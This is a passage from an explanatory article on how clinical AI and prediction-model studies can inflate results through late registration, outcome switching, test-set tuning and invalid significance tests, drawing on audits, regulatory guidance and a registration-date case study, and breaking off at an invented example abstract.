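| CONSORT-AI | "State which version of the AI algorithm was used" |
| PROBAST+AI | Judge the building and the testing of the model separately, looking at the patients, predictors, outcome and analysis |

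These items only require authors to disclose what they did. A team that had no protocol and registered nothing would comply fully with the first two TRIPOD+AI items by saying so. That statement is still useful, because readers learn that there is no plan to compare with the paper. Having to admit this may also make authors more likely to write a plan next time.

The version items are useful for a similar reason. If a trial's protocol lists version 2.1 of the software and the paper lists version 2.3, a reader can ask when the developers made the change and whether they had seen any results by then. But following the guideline won't show whether two different files were both labelled 2.1, because detecting that requires the model's hash.

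### The FDA's draft and the EU's AI Act

Regulators have more power than journals because they can keep a product off the market. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued on 7 January 2025, sets out what companies should submit when they apply to sell a device that uses AI. It is separate from the agency's final guidance on change control plans.

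The draft explains that FDA's reviewers need to know whether the test data are independent of the training data and "sequestered" from the developers. It asks companies for:

- a description of the controls that kept the test data out of development;
- the clinical sites that supplied the test data, which should generally differ from those used to build the model;
- the way the company chose the operating point;
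- the study protocols and statistical analysis plans, where a company would set out its performance criteria;
- any differences between the version it tested and the version it will release.

The last item is meant to help reviewers tell whether a company's model was "adjusted opportunistically" in light of the test data. Cleaning the test data can also raise a model's score, so the draft restricts that too. Under the draft, developers may remove incorrect or incomplete records from their training data, but should process test data only in ways that reflect the data the device will receive in use. The pneumonia team therefore couldn't drop blurred X-rays from the test set unless the finished software would also reject them.

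FDA can compare these documents, ask for more, inspect study sites and refuse the application. But the company itself describes its controls, and the documents may not show that an engineer looked at the test set on a shared drive. The company does have more reason than a paper's author to be truthful, since knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime.

The recommendations are not binding, and the latest available evidence indicates that the document is still a draft. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, director of the agency's device centre, has said it plans to issue a final version. The final version is on the "B-List", the lower-priority of the two lists in FDA's guidance agenda.

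The EU's AI Act requires companies to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment under EU device law. The assessor, called a notified body, reviews the company's technical documentation, which must include dated and signed test reports. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties, to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

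Unlike FDA's draft, the Act legally requires companies to define the metric in advance. However, it doesn't require them to publish the metric in a registry or give the test data to a custodian. A company could run ten private tests, define its thresholds, and then run an eleventh test that meets them, and the signed report of that test would show no irregularity.

Most published models never reach either regulator, so any checking is up to journals and readers. Collins and colleagues note that very few prediction models come into routine use, although researchers have published more than 400 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease alone.

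### When the data exist before the plan

If the pneumonia team registers its plan before enrolling the first patient, the registration date is evidence that nobody chose the metric after seeing the diagnoses.

When a study uses stored data, the registration date shows only when the team filed the plan. Suppose the team already has the X-rays and diagnoses of 1,000 patients. On Monday it tries the 24 combinations of metric, disease definition and exclusion rule described earlier. On Tuesday it registers the one with the best result, and on Wednesday it runs that analysis again and writes the paper. The registration precedes the reported analysis and the paper follows the plan exactly, so a check like COMPare's would find nothing wrong.

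The same trick works with a random split, which the team could repeat until it liked the result and then register as its plan.

PI-CAI was an intermediate case, because its organisers registered the study after they had the diagnoses but before the AI systems ran on the hidden test examinations.

The simplest remedy for other teams is to test on patients who arrive after registration. The pneumonia team could register on 1 March and use the X-rays and diagnoses from routine care from March to August. It would have to wait six months, but wouldn't need to recruit patients or change their care.

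If the team has to use older data, a custodian's access log is the next best evidence. The log should start when the hospital first extracts the data and record who opened which file and when. Even a complete log can't account for what doctors on the team remember about patients they treated. For a random split, the team can register a rule that uses a number nobody knows yet, such as the result of the next national lottery draw. This prevents the team from choosing a split that favors its model, but the team may still have looked at the data.

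Some journals offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the authors have results. If the plan is good, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever it finds, provided the authors follow the plan. This removes much of the temptation to search for a better result, and reviewers can ask what "optimal cut-off" means while the answer can still change the study. However, the review delays the test by weeks or months. With stored data, the journal also has to trust that the authors haven't already run the analysis, so a registered report works best with a custodian.

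### A date check: the successor to IDx-DR

Interpreting the difference between two dates takes longer than comparing them. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested LumineticsGo, a successor to IDx-DR that works with a cheaper handheld camera. The study enrolled 626 people with diabetes at eight primary care sites.

The paper describes the study as preregistered and states that the team registered it "before study start". But it also reports that enrolment began on 3 March 2023 and that the team registered the study on 29 March, 26 days later. Syfrah, a website that republishes registry data, shows the same two dates and lists 11 April as the day the study's entry became public.

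Registering 26 days after enrolment began probably broke no rule. The delay exceeds both the journals' deadline and the 21 days allowed by US law, but those deadlines apply to trials, and the paper and the registry both describe the study as observational. The paper's claim that registration came before the study started is still wrong by its own dates, unless "start" meant something other than enrolment.

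If the paper's account is accurate, the late registration did little harm, because early results are unlikely to have influenced the plan. About 60 of the 626 people had joined by 29 March if enrolment was steady. According to the paper, the company had locked the software before the study began, and a contractor, Fortrea, held the software, images and results in escrow. The company's staff and the statisticians couldn't see the software's diagnoses, and nobody did an interim analysis. The study's goals of 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity were also the ones that the IDx-DR trial had published in 2018.

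The details of the analysis matter more because the result was close. Sensitivity was 79.6%, with each eye counted separately, and its lower confidence limit was 75.1%. That was a tenth of a point above the goal, so a slightly different method could have made the study miss it. The registry entry gives the primary outcome as sensitivity and specificity "corrected for enrichment using logistic regression", but does not specify whether the team would count eyes or people. The paper describes a different method, which repeatedly resamples the data and allows for the similarity between a person's two eyes.

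That difference alone doesn't show that the team changed its plan. The entry is only a summary, and its current version dates from October 2024, so a reader would have to open the March 2023 version in the Record History tab to see what the team first registered. The full protocol and statistical plan, which accompany the paper, are a better guide to the method. The paper reports that the team finished the detailed statistical plan before locking the database, which could have been months after registration. One secondary measure is the share of all patients with the disease that a system would find once clinics adopt it. The paper calls this analysis post hoc in one passage and prespecified in another.

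Counting by person gives a lower limit of 76.9%, so the software would have met the goal either way. But the registration date can't show whether the team chose its method before seeing any results. That depends on when Fortrea first released them, which a dated escrow log could show.

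## How often published results depart from the plan

Readers can compare a published result with its plan only if the plan is public, and most papers on clinical AI don't cite one. *Discrepancies in reported results between trial registries and journal articles* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found 28,248 publications on the use of AI in clinical settings up to the end of 2023. Only 1,863, or 6.6%, gave a registration number.

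The journals' rule covers only trials, so the other 93% didn't necessarily break it. Some authors may also have registered a study without giving its number in the paper.

A registration number also doesn't prove that the plan came before the study. He et al. matched 488 articles to registered studies and found that 181 appeared within a year of the study's start date. They suspect that some teams registered late because a journal asked for a registration number, although a study of stored X-rays can also take less than a year. White, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *Planned but ever published?*, examined 928 prediction-model studies on ClinicalTrials.gov and found that 74 were already complete when the investigators registered them.

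Randomised trials do better, partly because journals require registration. *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, by Cristea, Naudet and colleagues, examined a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024 across all fields of medicine. Investigators had registered 69 of them (53%) prospectively, allowing a delay of up to 30 days. Of the other 61, 27 were registered late, with a typical delay of 632 days, and 28 didn't mention registration. The journal's instructions required prospective registration for 24 of these 61 trials.

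Trials in some specialties are registered more often. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a study of trials in gastroenterology and hepatology journals, found that 249 of 362 trials (69%) published between 2017 and 2021 had been registered prospectively. Many randomised trials of AI are in this specialty because developers often test software that helps doctors find polyps during colonoscopy.

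### Changes to outcomes

He and colleagues also compared what investigators reported in the registry with what they reported in journals. They started with 3,710 registered studies of AI, about half of them observational. Only 26 had results in both places, and none of the 28 articles from those studies agreed completely with the registry.

| Compared item | Articles that differed from the registry | Direction of the difference |
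|---|---|---|
| Enrolment or study groups | 9 (32.1%) | |
| Number of primary outcomes | 6 (21.4%) | 2 articles had fewer, 4 had more |
| Description of the primary outcome | 4 (14.3%) | |
| Size of the effect on the primary outcome | 6 (21.4%) | Missing information prevented the comparison for another 9 |
| Number of secondary outcomes | 19 (67.9%) | 15 articles had fewer, 4 had more |
| Number of adverse events | 16 (57.1%) | 15 articles had fewer, 1 had more |

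The missing adverse events are the most worrying, because a doctor who reads only the article may think the software is safer than it is. The missing secondary outcomes are harder to interpret. Teams are asked to enter every outcome in the registry, but journals limit article length, and a team may save some results for a second paper. Across the 26 studies, the registries contained 309 outcomes and the articles contained 110.

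The comparison is also too small to give precise percentages. With 28 articles, the true share with a different number of primary outcomes could be from about 10% to 40%. He and colleagues also counted it as a discrepancy when an article reported more outcomes than the registry listed.

More importantly, the study compared the results in the registry with those in the paper, and neither is the plan. Suppose the pneumonia team planned to report sensitivity, was disappointed, and reported AUC in both places. He and colleagues would have found no discrepancy in the primary outcome. If the team had instead kept to its plan but left two secondary outcomes for a later paper, the comparison would have shown a discrepancy. The study shows that articles on AI trials are often incomplete, but it can't show how often the trials departed from their plans.

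Cristea and colleagues compared plans with papers for the 69 prospectively registered trials and found that 24 (35%) had a substantive change to the primary outcome, such as a different measure or time of measurement. They could not compare another eight because the paper didn't identify its primary outcome or the registry entry was too vague. The remaining 37 trials, or 28% of the original 130, were registered on time and reported their planned primary outcome. One researcher did all the comparisons, so a second reader might have judged some of them differently.

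The 35% figure is typical of medical research. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pools 89 audits (studies that compare plans with papers) from a search in December 2019. It estimates that 29% to 37% of studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% in a secondary one. The audits varied so much that a new one could reasonably find primary-outcome discrepancies in 10% to 68% of studies. An earlier review, *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015), found a median of 31% across 27 audits. The 2023 review includes most of those audits, so the two estimates are not independent.

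Authors rarely disclose departures from the plan. According to the 2023 review, only 4% to 19% of studies with an outcome discrepancy mentioned it. COMPare found the same problem in leading medical journals.

Some changes are visible only in the registry's Record History tab. Of 1,746 randomised trials completed at German university medical centres between 2009 and 2017, 23% changed a primary outcome in the registry after the trial began. Most of these changes were minor, such as added detail, but 8% of the trials added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped it with a secondary one. In a random sample of 292 trials, 41% had a paper that differed from the latest registry entry. In another 14%, the paper matched the latest entry but not an earlier one. Only two of the 161 papers from trials with any change mentioned it.

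It is less clear how much these changes inflate results. In the 2023 review, 49% to 66% of outcome discrepancies favoured a statistically significant result. Jones and colleagues found a similar median of 50%, but in some audits it was impossible to judge the effect of the change for as many as half of the trials. In the seven audits in the 2023 review that allowed the comparison, studies with significant results were slightly less likely to contain a discrepancy than those without. If investigators usually switched outcomes to rescue a failed study, one would expect the opposite. Some probably do, while others change an outcome for practical reasons or describe it carelessly in the registry.

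### Changes to the analysis

A team can keep its primary outcome and still change how it calculates the result. Cro, Forbes and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses*, checked 101 randomised trials published in six leading medical journals in early 2018. For 89 of them, a protocol or statistical plan describing the main analysis was publicly available. The researchers compared four parts of the earliest available version with the paper:

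- which patients the analysis included;
- the statistical model;
- the patient characteristics, such as age, that the analysis adjusted for;
- the treatment of missing data.

In 54 of the 89 trials (61%), at least one of these differed without explanation. Only 22 trials had no unexplained discrepancy, and the papers on the other 13 described their methods too poorly to tell. Discrepancies were most common in the statistical model (31 trials), followed by the choice of patients (28). Twelve trials excluded additional patients without saying why, as the pneumonia team would be doing if it dropped portable X-rays after seeing the errors.

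Cro and colleagues counted two kinds of discrepancy. One was a change, such as analysing only the patients who completed treatment when the plan was to analyse all patients. The other was an "addition", where the plan had left a choice open and the investigators could have made it after seeing the data. For missing data, 13 of the 16 unexplained discrepancies were additions, so most reflected gaps in the plans rather than departures from them.

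More detailed plans seem to help: 48% of trials with a separate statistical analysis plan had an unexplained discrepancy, compared with 74% of those with only a protocol. Unexplained discrepancies were also less common when the plan became public with the paper or later (47%) than when it was public beforehand (74%). One likely reason is that documents released with a paper are often later versions that the team had already brought into line with the analysis, which can make adherence look better than it was. Only 41 of the 89 plans were dated before recruitment began, and 21 had no date. Only 11 of the 101 trials reported that the statistician was blinded until the team signed off the statistical plan.

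Cro and colleagues chose prominent journals, so trials published elsewhere may well depart from their plans more often. Practice seems to have improved over the longer term. Cro and colleagues cite an earlier study of 70 Danish trials approved in 1994 and 1995, which found unexplained discrepancies in the statistical model in 60% and in the treatment of missing data in 80%. The corresponding figures for 2018 were 35% and 18%.

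These audits don't show how often researchers change the metric, cut-off or test set in an accuracy study of a machine-learning model. Of the 89 audits in the 2023 review, 87 concerned clinical trials or systematic reviews, and the other two were in economics and psychology. The review's categories include outcomes, sample size, eligibility and analysis, but not cut-offs or model versions. It would be wrong to apply the 35% from randomised trials to accuracy studies, where the true share could easily be higher because researchers have more choices to make and fewer rules to follow.

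Vague plans would also make accuracy studies harder to audit. Of the 928 study entries that White and colleagues examined, 704 described plans to build a new model. Only 252 of those mentioned testing the model in the same study, and fewer than half of the 252 named a specific method. If an entry states only that the team will "validate" its model, the team could use either a random split of the training hospital's patients or a locked test set from five other hospitals without departing from the plan.

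### Results that never appear

A team that dislikes its result can also leave it unpublished. This is a greater departure from the plan than changing an outcome, but it leaves readers no paper to check against the plan.

When weaker results go unpublished, the literature overstates how well models perform, even if every published study followed its plan. Suppose many teams test pneumonia models with a true sensitivity of 80%, each on 200 patients with pneumonia. If only the teams that scored above 80% publish, the average published sensitivity will be about 82%, because those teams scored higher by chance.

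White and colleagues looked for papers from their 928 studies, which were registered between 2000 and March 2022. By November 2023, they had found at least one matching paper for 137 studies (15%). Because about half of the studies had been registered only since 2020, the team also estimated the share with a paper at different times after a study started. It was about 3% after two years, 12% after five and 27% after ten.

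Hidden results can explain only part of the remaining 73%. When the team downloaded the entries, 35% of the studies were still recruiting and only 27% were marked as complete. Others had probably run out of money or patients. The search may also have missed papers that didn't mention the registration number.

In *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care*, Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem by counting only completed studies. They found 316 studies involving AI on ClinicalTrials.gov that had finished before 2021 and checked whether results appeared in the registry or a journal within three years.

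| Completed studies | Number | Results available within three years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 316 | 65 (20.6%) |
| Observational studies | 180 | 24 (13.3%) |
| All trials | 136 | 41 (30.1%) |
| Randomised trials | 74 | 27 (36.5%) |

Maru and colleagues found no results for 79.4% of the completed studies. Observational studies, which include most accuracy studies, lacked results most often. The true share without results is probably somewhat lower, because Maru and colleagues counted an article only if they could link it to the registration number and found a term for AI in its title, abstract or keywords.

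Delayed or missing publication also affects trials outside AI. Maru and colleagues cite a study of trials that a Spanish hospital's ethics committee approved long before the current interest in machine learning. Journals had published results from 31% of those trials within three years of completion, compared with 25% of the AI trials.

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for registered trials of every AI device that FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a trial. Twelve devices had results in the registry and 12 had a published paper. Most of the trials measured accuracy or another indirect outcome, and only three had a primary endpoint such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

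The title overstates the evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through registration numbers in FDA's summaries of the devices, so they would miss a trial if the summary didn't give its number or if it began after the device was authorised. They found only three trials for 1,059 radiology devices, so few that the method probably missed some. The count is better evidence of how rarely FDA's summaries lead a reader to a registered plan. Companies may well have given the agency study protocols for many of the other devices, but a hospital choosing between products can't compare those protocols with the advertised results.

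### What reports of AI trials leave out

Even when a trial is registered and published, the paper may not contain enough information to check it. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, compared 65 randomised trials of AI with the CONSORT-AI guideline. All the trials were published after the guideline came out in September 2020. The median trial complied with 90% of the items, but compliance was poor on several that a reader needs in order to check the plan.

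| Item | Trials that complied |
|---|---|
| Version of the algorithm | 20% |
| Access to the full protocol | 31% |
| Access to the AI system or its code | 42% |
| Treatment of poor-quality or missing input data | 63% |
| Analysis of the system's errors | 77% |

The guideline has 51 items, so a paper could omit all five of these and still score 90%. Only about 13 of the 65 trials reported which version of the algorithm they tested. For the others, a hospital can't tell whether the version it would be buying is the one tested.

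Only ten trials reported using CONSORT-AI. Their median compliance was 96%, compared with 84% for the 41 trials that mentioned no reporting guideline. Careful authors may be more likely both to use a guideline and to report well, so the guideline may not explain the whole difference. Only two of the 52 journals that published the trials required CONSORT-AI, and one recommended it.

The protocols have similar gaps. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) covers 19 published trials and 21 protocols. Eleven of the protocols (52%) stated the version of the algorithm. Only two explained how investigators would handle poor-quality or missing input data, which left that choice open in the other 19.

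In Zhong and colleagues' sample, 63% of the 19 published trials gave the version of the AI system, about three times the share that Martindale and colleagues found. Reporting may have improved over time, and more than half of the primary care trials appeared in 2023 or 2024. Eight of the 19 used large language models, whose version is often part of the product's name. Chance could also account for some of the difference because the sample is so small.

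### Whether registration changes results

If investigators often choose outcomes after seeing results, registration should make positive findings less common. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which collected 55 large trials of heart treatments (drugs and dietary supplements) funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later.

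The investigators registered all 25 later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing, but none of the 30 earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose their main result afterwards, they could have reported a success in nearly half of the later trials, close to the earlier rate. This shows that there was an opportunity to switch outcomes, but not that the earlier investigators did so.

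Registration coincides exactly with the year 2000, so anything else that changed around then could also explain the drop between the two periods. Kaplan and Irvin consider several other explanations.

| Other explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Later trials compared new treatments with effective ones instead of placebos | Unlikely: 60% of earlier trials and 64% of later ones used a placebo |
| Journals became more willing to publish disappointing results | Unlikely to explain much: nearly all trials of this size reach publication |
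| Routine heart care improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add | Plausible |
| The institute became more involved in designing and running the trials | Plausible: it was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials |

The earlier and later trials also measured different things. In ten of the 17 earlier successes, the primary outcome was a measure such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which is easier to improve than the risk of a heart attack. Most of the later trials counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events. However, this difference doesn't explain the whole drop. Among trials that counted such events, seven of 14 succeeded before 2000 and one of 21 afterwards, by a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list.

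Another problem is that Kaplan and Irvin recorded whether a trial was registered before publication, which can be long after enrolment begins. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, the year the registry opened to the public, so many of them probably registered after patients had enrolled. In those trials, the institute's own oversight or an earlier protocol may have done more than the registry to determine the primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin say that their study can't establish that registration caused the change.

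A fairer test compares registered and unregistered trials of the same treatment. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, did this using meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials on one question. Their main analysis covered 32 meta-analyses containing 165 trials and, within each meta-analysis, compared prospectively registered trials with those registered late or not at all.

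Each treatment's effect was measured with an odds ratio, where a number below 1 means that fewer treated patients had the bad outcome. On average, the odds ratio in trials without prospective registration was 0.81 times that in prospectively registered trials. For example, if prospectively registered trials of a drug gave an odds ratio of 0.80, the other trials would give about 0.65, a noticeably larger benefit. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.81 ran from 0.65 to 1.02, which just includes 1, so chance could explain the difference.

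This design removes the problem of comparing different treatments, but registered trials still differ from unregistered ones. The prospectively registered trials had a median of 242 participants, compared with 87 for the unregistered ones, and small trials tend to report larger effects whether or not they are registered. Funding may have the opposite effect, because companies are more likely both to follow registration rules and to report favourable results. Dechartres and colleagues didn't have enough trials to separate these influences. They also cite two earlier studies whose results differ. In cardiology, trials reported as registered were less likely to have positive findings, while in cancer research, registered and unregistered trials were equally likely to favour the new drug.

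## Judging a paper that has no plan to compare it with

When a paper has no public plan, readers can still look for signs that the team tuned its model on the test set. Some signs appear only across thousands of papers, but others are visible in a single abstract.

### AUCs that cluster just above round numbers

Authors often describe an AUC with a word. One source calls 0.7 to 0.8 "acceptable" and 0.8 to 0.9 "excellent", while another calls the same ranges "fair" and "good". These boundaries have no scientific basis, but they give a team with an AUC of 0.79 a reason to want 0.81. If many teams act on that reason, published AUCs should be scarce just below the boundaries and common just above them.

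*Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) looked for this pattern. The team wrote a program that searched more than 19 million abstracts from PubMed, a large medical database, for AUCs. It found 306,888 values in about 97,000 abstracts. Roughly 30% of the values were confidence limits, which the team analysed separately.

The team left out values with one decimal place, such as "0.8", because rounding alone would pile these up at bin boundaries. They sorted the other values into bins 0.01 wide. Nobody knows what the distribution would look like without tuning, but there is no reason to expect a sudden jump at 0.8 across thousands of unrelated models for different diseases. The team therefore fitted a smooth curve (a spline) that was flexible enough to follow the overall shape of the distribution but too stiff to bend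 around a single bin. A bin's excess or shortfall is the difference between its count and the curve.

There was a clear excess of AUCs just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and a shortfall just below each, with thousands of unexpected values in all. The pattern remained when the team kept only the highest AUC from each abstract. There was also an odd excess of lower confidence limits between 0.56 and 0.57. White and colleagues suggest that some researchers wanted a limit safely above 0.5, but this explanation is less convincing because a limit of 0.55 already excludes 0.5.

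They list a dozen ways to raise an AUC, which fall into four groups:

- **Data:** picking the most favourable dataset, collecting more patients until the AUC is high enough, removing patients who are hard to fit, or trying several methods of filling in missing values.
- **Outcome and predictors:** switching to an easier outcome, trying hundreds of combinations of predictors or several ways of splitting one into "high" and "low", or including a blood test taken after the diagnosis.
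- **Model and test:** trying several kinds of model, choosing the luckiest random split, or testing on the training patients.
- **Reporting:** rounding 0.79 up to 0.8.

Some of these are acceptable if the team then tests the model properly and reports how many models it fitted. White and colleagues also note that researchers may believe they are following standard practice.

### Could journals have caused the pattern?

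Journals could produce the same pattern by preferring papers with an AUC above 0.8. To check, White and colleagues looked separately at *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results and doesn't select papers for novelty or impact. The pattern was similar there, with many more AUCs just above 0.8 than just below. They take this as some evidence that authors rather than journals are responsible.

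The *PLOS ONE* result makes it unlikely that editors' preferences explain everything, but it doesn't show that authors tuned their models. A team that gets an AUC of 0.79 might adjust the model until it reaches 0.81 or might never write the paper. Either choice contributes to the shortfall below 0.8, since *PLOS ONE* can publish only what authors send it. The podcast Skeptics Guide to Emergency Medicine (2025) agreed that tuning is likely but objected that the study hadn't fully explored publication bias. It also noted that authors may put their best AUC in the abstract and the others in the full text.

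Economists have better data on this question. *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) examined manuscripts submitted to an economics journal, including rejected ones. The results already clustered around the usual thresholds for statistical significance when the manuscripts arrived, and peer review as a whole barely changed this. *Reproduction report on Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias* (de Gendre and Salamanca) reanalysed the data and supported the main claims.

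Brodeur and colleagues also surveyed economists about what they do before submitting. About 30% had abandoned a study or withheld a paper in the previous five years after finding no effect. About 26% had at some point chosen variables after looking at the results, and 18% had excluded or reclassified data after seeing what difference it made. If medical researchers behave similarly, the excess AUCs come from both shelved studies and tuned models, in unknown proportions. Shelving could be common, since White and colleagues later estimated that most registered prediction-model studies have no paper after ten years.

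Either way, published AUCs are too high on average. But the pattern doesn't show which papers are at fault. Suppose the smooth curve predicts 5,000 values between 0.80 and 0.81, and papers report 6,000. One in six is surplus, but you can't tell from an AUC of 0.81 whether it is one of them. The excesses also don't measure how common tuning is, because a team that raises its AUC from 0.74 to 0.78 doesn't cross a boundary.

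### Small improvements on small test sets

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image analysis. More than 80% of the papers claimed that their method outperformed earlier ones. Some papers were about classification, such as deciding whether an image shows a disease. Others were about segmentation, which means outlining a tumour or organ, and usually measured success with the Dice score, where 1 is perfect overlap with an expert's outline.

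| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers examined | 126 | 221 |
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Median lead over the second-best method | 0.01 (accuracy) | 0.01 (Dice score) |
| Papers with a significance test | 13% | 10% |
| Papers with enough detail for the calculation below | 43 | 131 |
| More than a 5% chance of a false claim | 86% | 53% |
| More than a 30% chance of a false claim | 58% | 25% |

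A "false claim" here means that the second-best method is actually at least as good as the winner. Christodoulou and colleagues used a Bayesian calculation to estimate the probability of a false claim. They started by assuming that all possible accuracies were equally likely, then updated on the reported results.

Suppose a new model gets 405 of 500 images right (81%) and an old one gets 400 right (80%). Only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to show which is better, and papers rarely report how many there are. Christodoulou and colleagues therefore assumed that both models get the same 67% of the images right, the median in their own tests of five networks on 12 tasks. That is 335 images, which leaves 70 that only the new model got right and 65 that only the old one did. This is weak evidence that the new model is better, and the calculation gives a 33% chance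 that it is not.

Models that agree more often give stronger evidence, as the table shows for the same two accuracies.

| How similar the models' errors are | Only new model right | Only old model right | Chance that the new model is no better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% of images right for both, as assumed | 70 | 65 | 33% |
| Correlation of 0.6, as on ImageNet | 34 | 29 | 27% |
| Correlation of 0.9, as for near-copies | 10 | 5 | 11% |

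The assumption that both models are right about 67% of the images works badly for accurate models. Two models with accuracies of 95% and 94% must both be right about at least 89% of the images, so the researchers' rule replaces 67% with 89%. But at 89% the models never get the same image wrong, which is unrealistic because models tend to get the same blurred images wrong. Assuming no shared errors exaggerates the chance of a false claim. The researchers repeated the analysis with 83%, but at these accuracies the rule would again replace it with 89%.

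The 5% threshold is less sensitive to this problem than the 30% threshold. With a lead of one percentage point on 500 images, the chance of a false claim falls below 5% only if the old model was right and the new model wrong on at most one image. Few pairs of models agree that closely, so the 86% figure is probably close to correct for papers of this kind, although it comes from only 43 of them. The 58% figure could be considerably too high.

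For segmentation, the calculation uses the average difference in Dice score, the variation in scores between images, and an assumed correlation of 0.67 between the two methods. Each image is scored on a scale rather than as right or wrong, which is why segmentation papers did better with far fewer images. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that supporting a lead of 0.01 takes at least 4,000 test images for classification (eight times the median) and 620 for segmentation (ten times the median).

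Even without any tuning, an honest team that tests two models once can make a false claim of this kind because of a lucky one-point lead. The calculation ignores tuning, so the true chance of a false claim is higher if a team tried 20 versions of its own model on the test set and only one of the old model.

### Significance tests that count the same patients repeatedly

Papers that do include a significance test often use an invalid one. In tenfold cross-validation, a team divides its patients into ten groups, or folds, trains the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every fold has been the test fold. Comparing two models this way gives ten differences in performance. The usual tests require these differences to be independent, which they aren't, because any two training sets share eight of their nine folds.

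Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, searched journals with high impact factors for papers from June 2020 to June 2025 that compared models with cross-validation. Of 1,875 such papers, 1,008 didn't clearly report a significance test or confidence interval. The researchers excluded others, mostly because their methods were unclear or didn't use results from the folds, which left 210 papers to check. In 204 of these (97%), the test ignored the dependence between folds. The problem was about as common in papers that shared their data and code as in those that didn't. Zeng and colleagues admit they have made the same mistake.

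To measure how often the usual tests find a false difference, the researchers made two copies of a dataset, scrambled the same share of the labels at random in each, and trained the same kind of model on both. Neither model should be better on average, so a valid test should find a difference at most 5% of the time. The usual tests found one about 19% of the time. When the researchers repeated the cross-validation 30 times, as some experts recommend for stability, the rate rose to 77%, because repetition produces 300 differences from the same patients and the tests treat them as independent.

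Readers can make a rough correction themselves with the corrected resampled t-test, an existing method that assumes the correlation between folds equals the share of patients in each fold, which is 10% in tenfold cross-validation. With J differences, this multiplies the standard error by √(1 + J/9), or about 1.5 for one round and 5.9 for 30 rounds. A t value of 3.0, normally clearly significant, falls to 2.1 or 0.5, neither of which is significant. In some of Zeng and colleagues' simulations, even this test gave slightly too many false positives. They propose a test that splits the patients into two separate halves and cross-validates within each, but this leaves only half the data for training.

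Zeng and colleagues stress that an invalid test doesn't make the finding false, since a large difference may still be significant under a valid one. An invalid test also isn't evidence of tuning. Zeng and colleagues attribute such tests to a gap in researchers' training.

### Six questions to ask about a paper

For a single paper, a reader can go through the choices that most often inflate a result.

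| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the test set? | Another hospital or a custodian, who ran a frozen model once | The developers, who split their own data |
| How many models did the team try? | A stated number, with the choice made on tuning data | "The best-performing model", with no number or no mention of the data used to choose it |
| Where did the cut-off come from? | Tuning data or an earlier study | An "optimal" cut-off from an unnamed source |
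| Does the metric match the stated use? | Sensitivity at a fixed cut-off, for a model that sends patients home | Only AUC or accuracy |
| Were patients excluded after testing? | No: the team applied a written rule before running the model | The paper doesn't give the timing, or the reason depends on the model's output |
| Does the interval fit the claim? | The claim holds across the whole interval | The claim holds only for the estimate, or there is no interval |

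A confidence interval accounts only for chance differences in which patients were included in the test. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, found that the number of patients needed for a trustworthy interval ranges from a few dozen to several thousand, depending partly on the metric. An interval from one hospital also provides little information about how the model will perform at another. According to *Instability of the AUROC of clinical prediction models* (2025), when researchers have tested a model in fewer than five settings, the usual methods "grossly underestimate" the uncertainty about its AUC in a new setting.

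Warning signs mostly show that tuning was possible. Proof that it happened usually has to come from the authors' description of what they did, or from their code.

Arithmetic can also prove that a paper's reported scores can't all be right. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, describe a method that checks whether any whole numbers of correct and incorrect answers could produce the published scores. They offer it as free software, *mlscorecheck* (2023). One study they tested predicted premature birth from 300 recordings, 38 of them from premature births. Its scores were impossible with the original recordings alone, but possible if the team had added artificial recordings of premature births before dividing the data, a form of leakage that puts near-copies of test recordings in the training set. This result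 suggests leakage but doesn't prove it.

### An audit of an invented abstract

Suppose a journal publishes this abstract, with no protocol or registration number.

1. We developed a deep-learning model that rules out heart failure from an electrocardiogram, so that emergency patients with a negative result can go home without a heart ultrasound.
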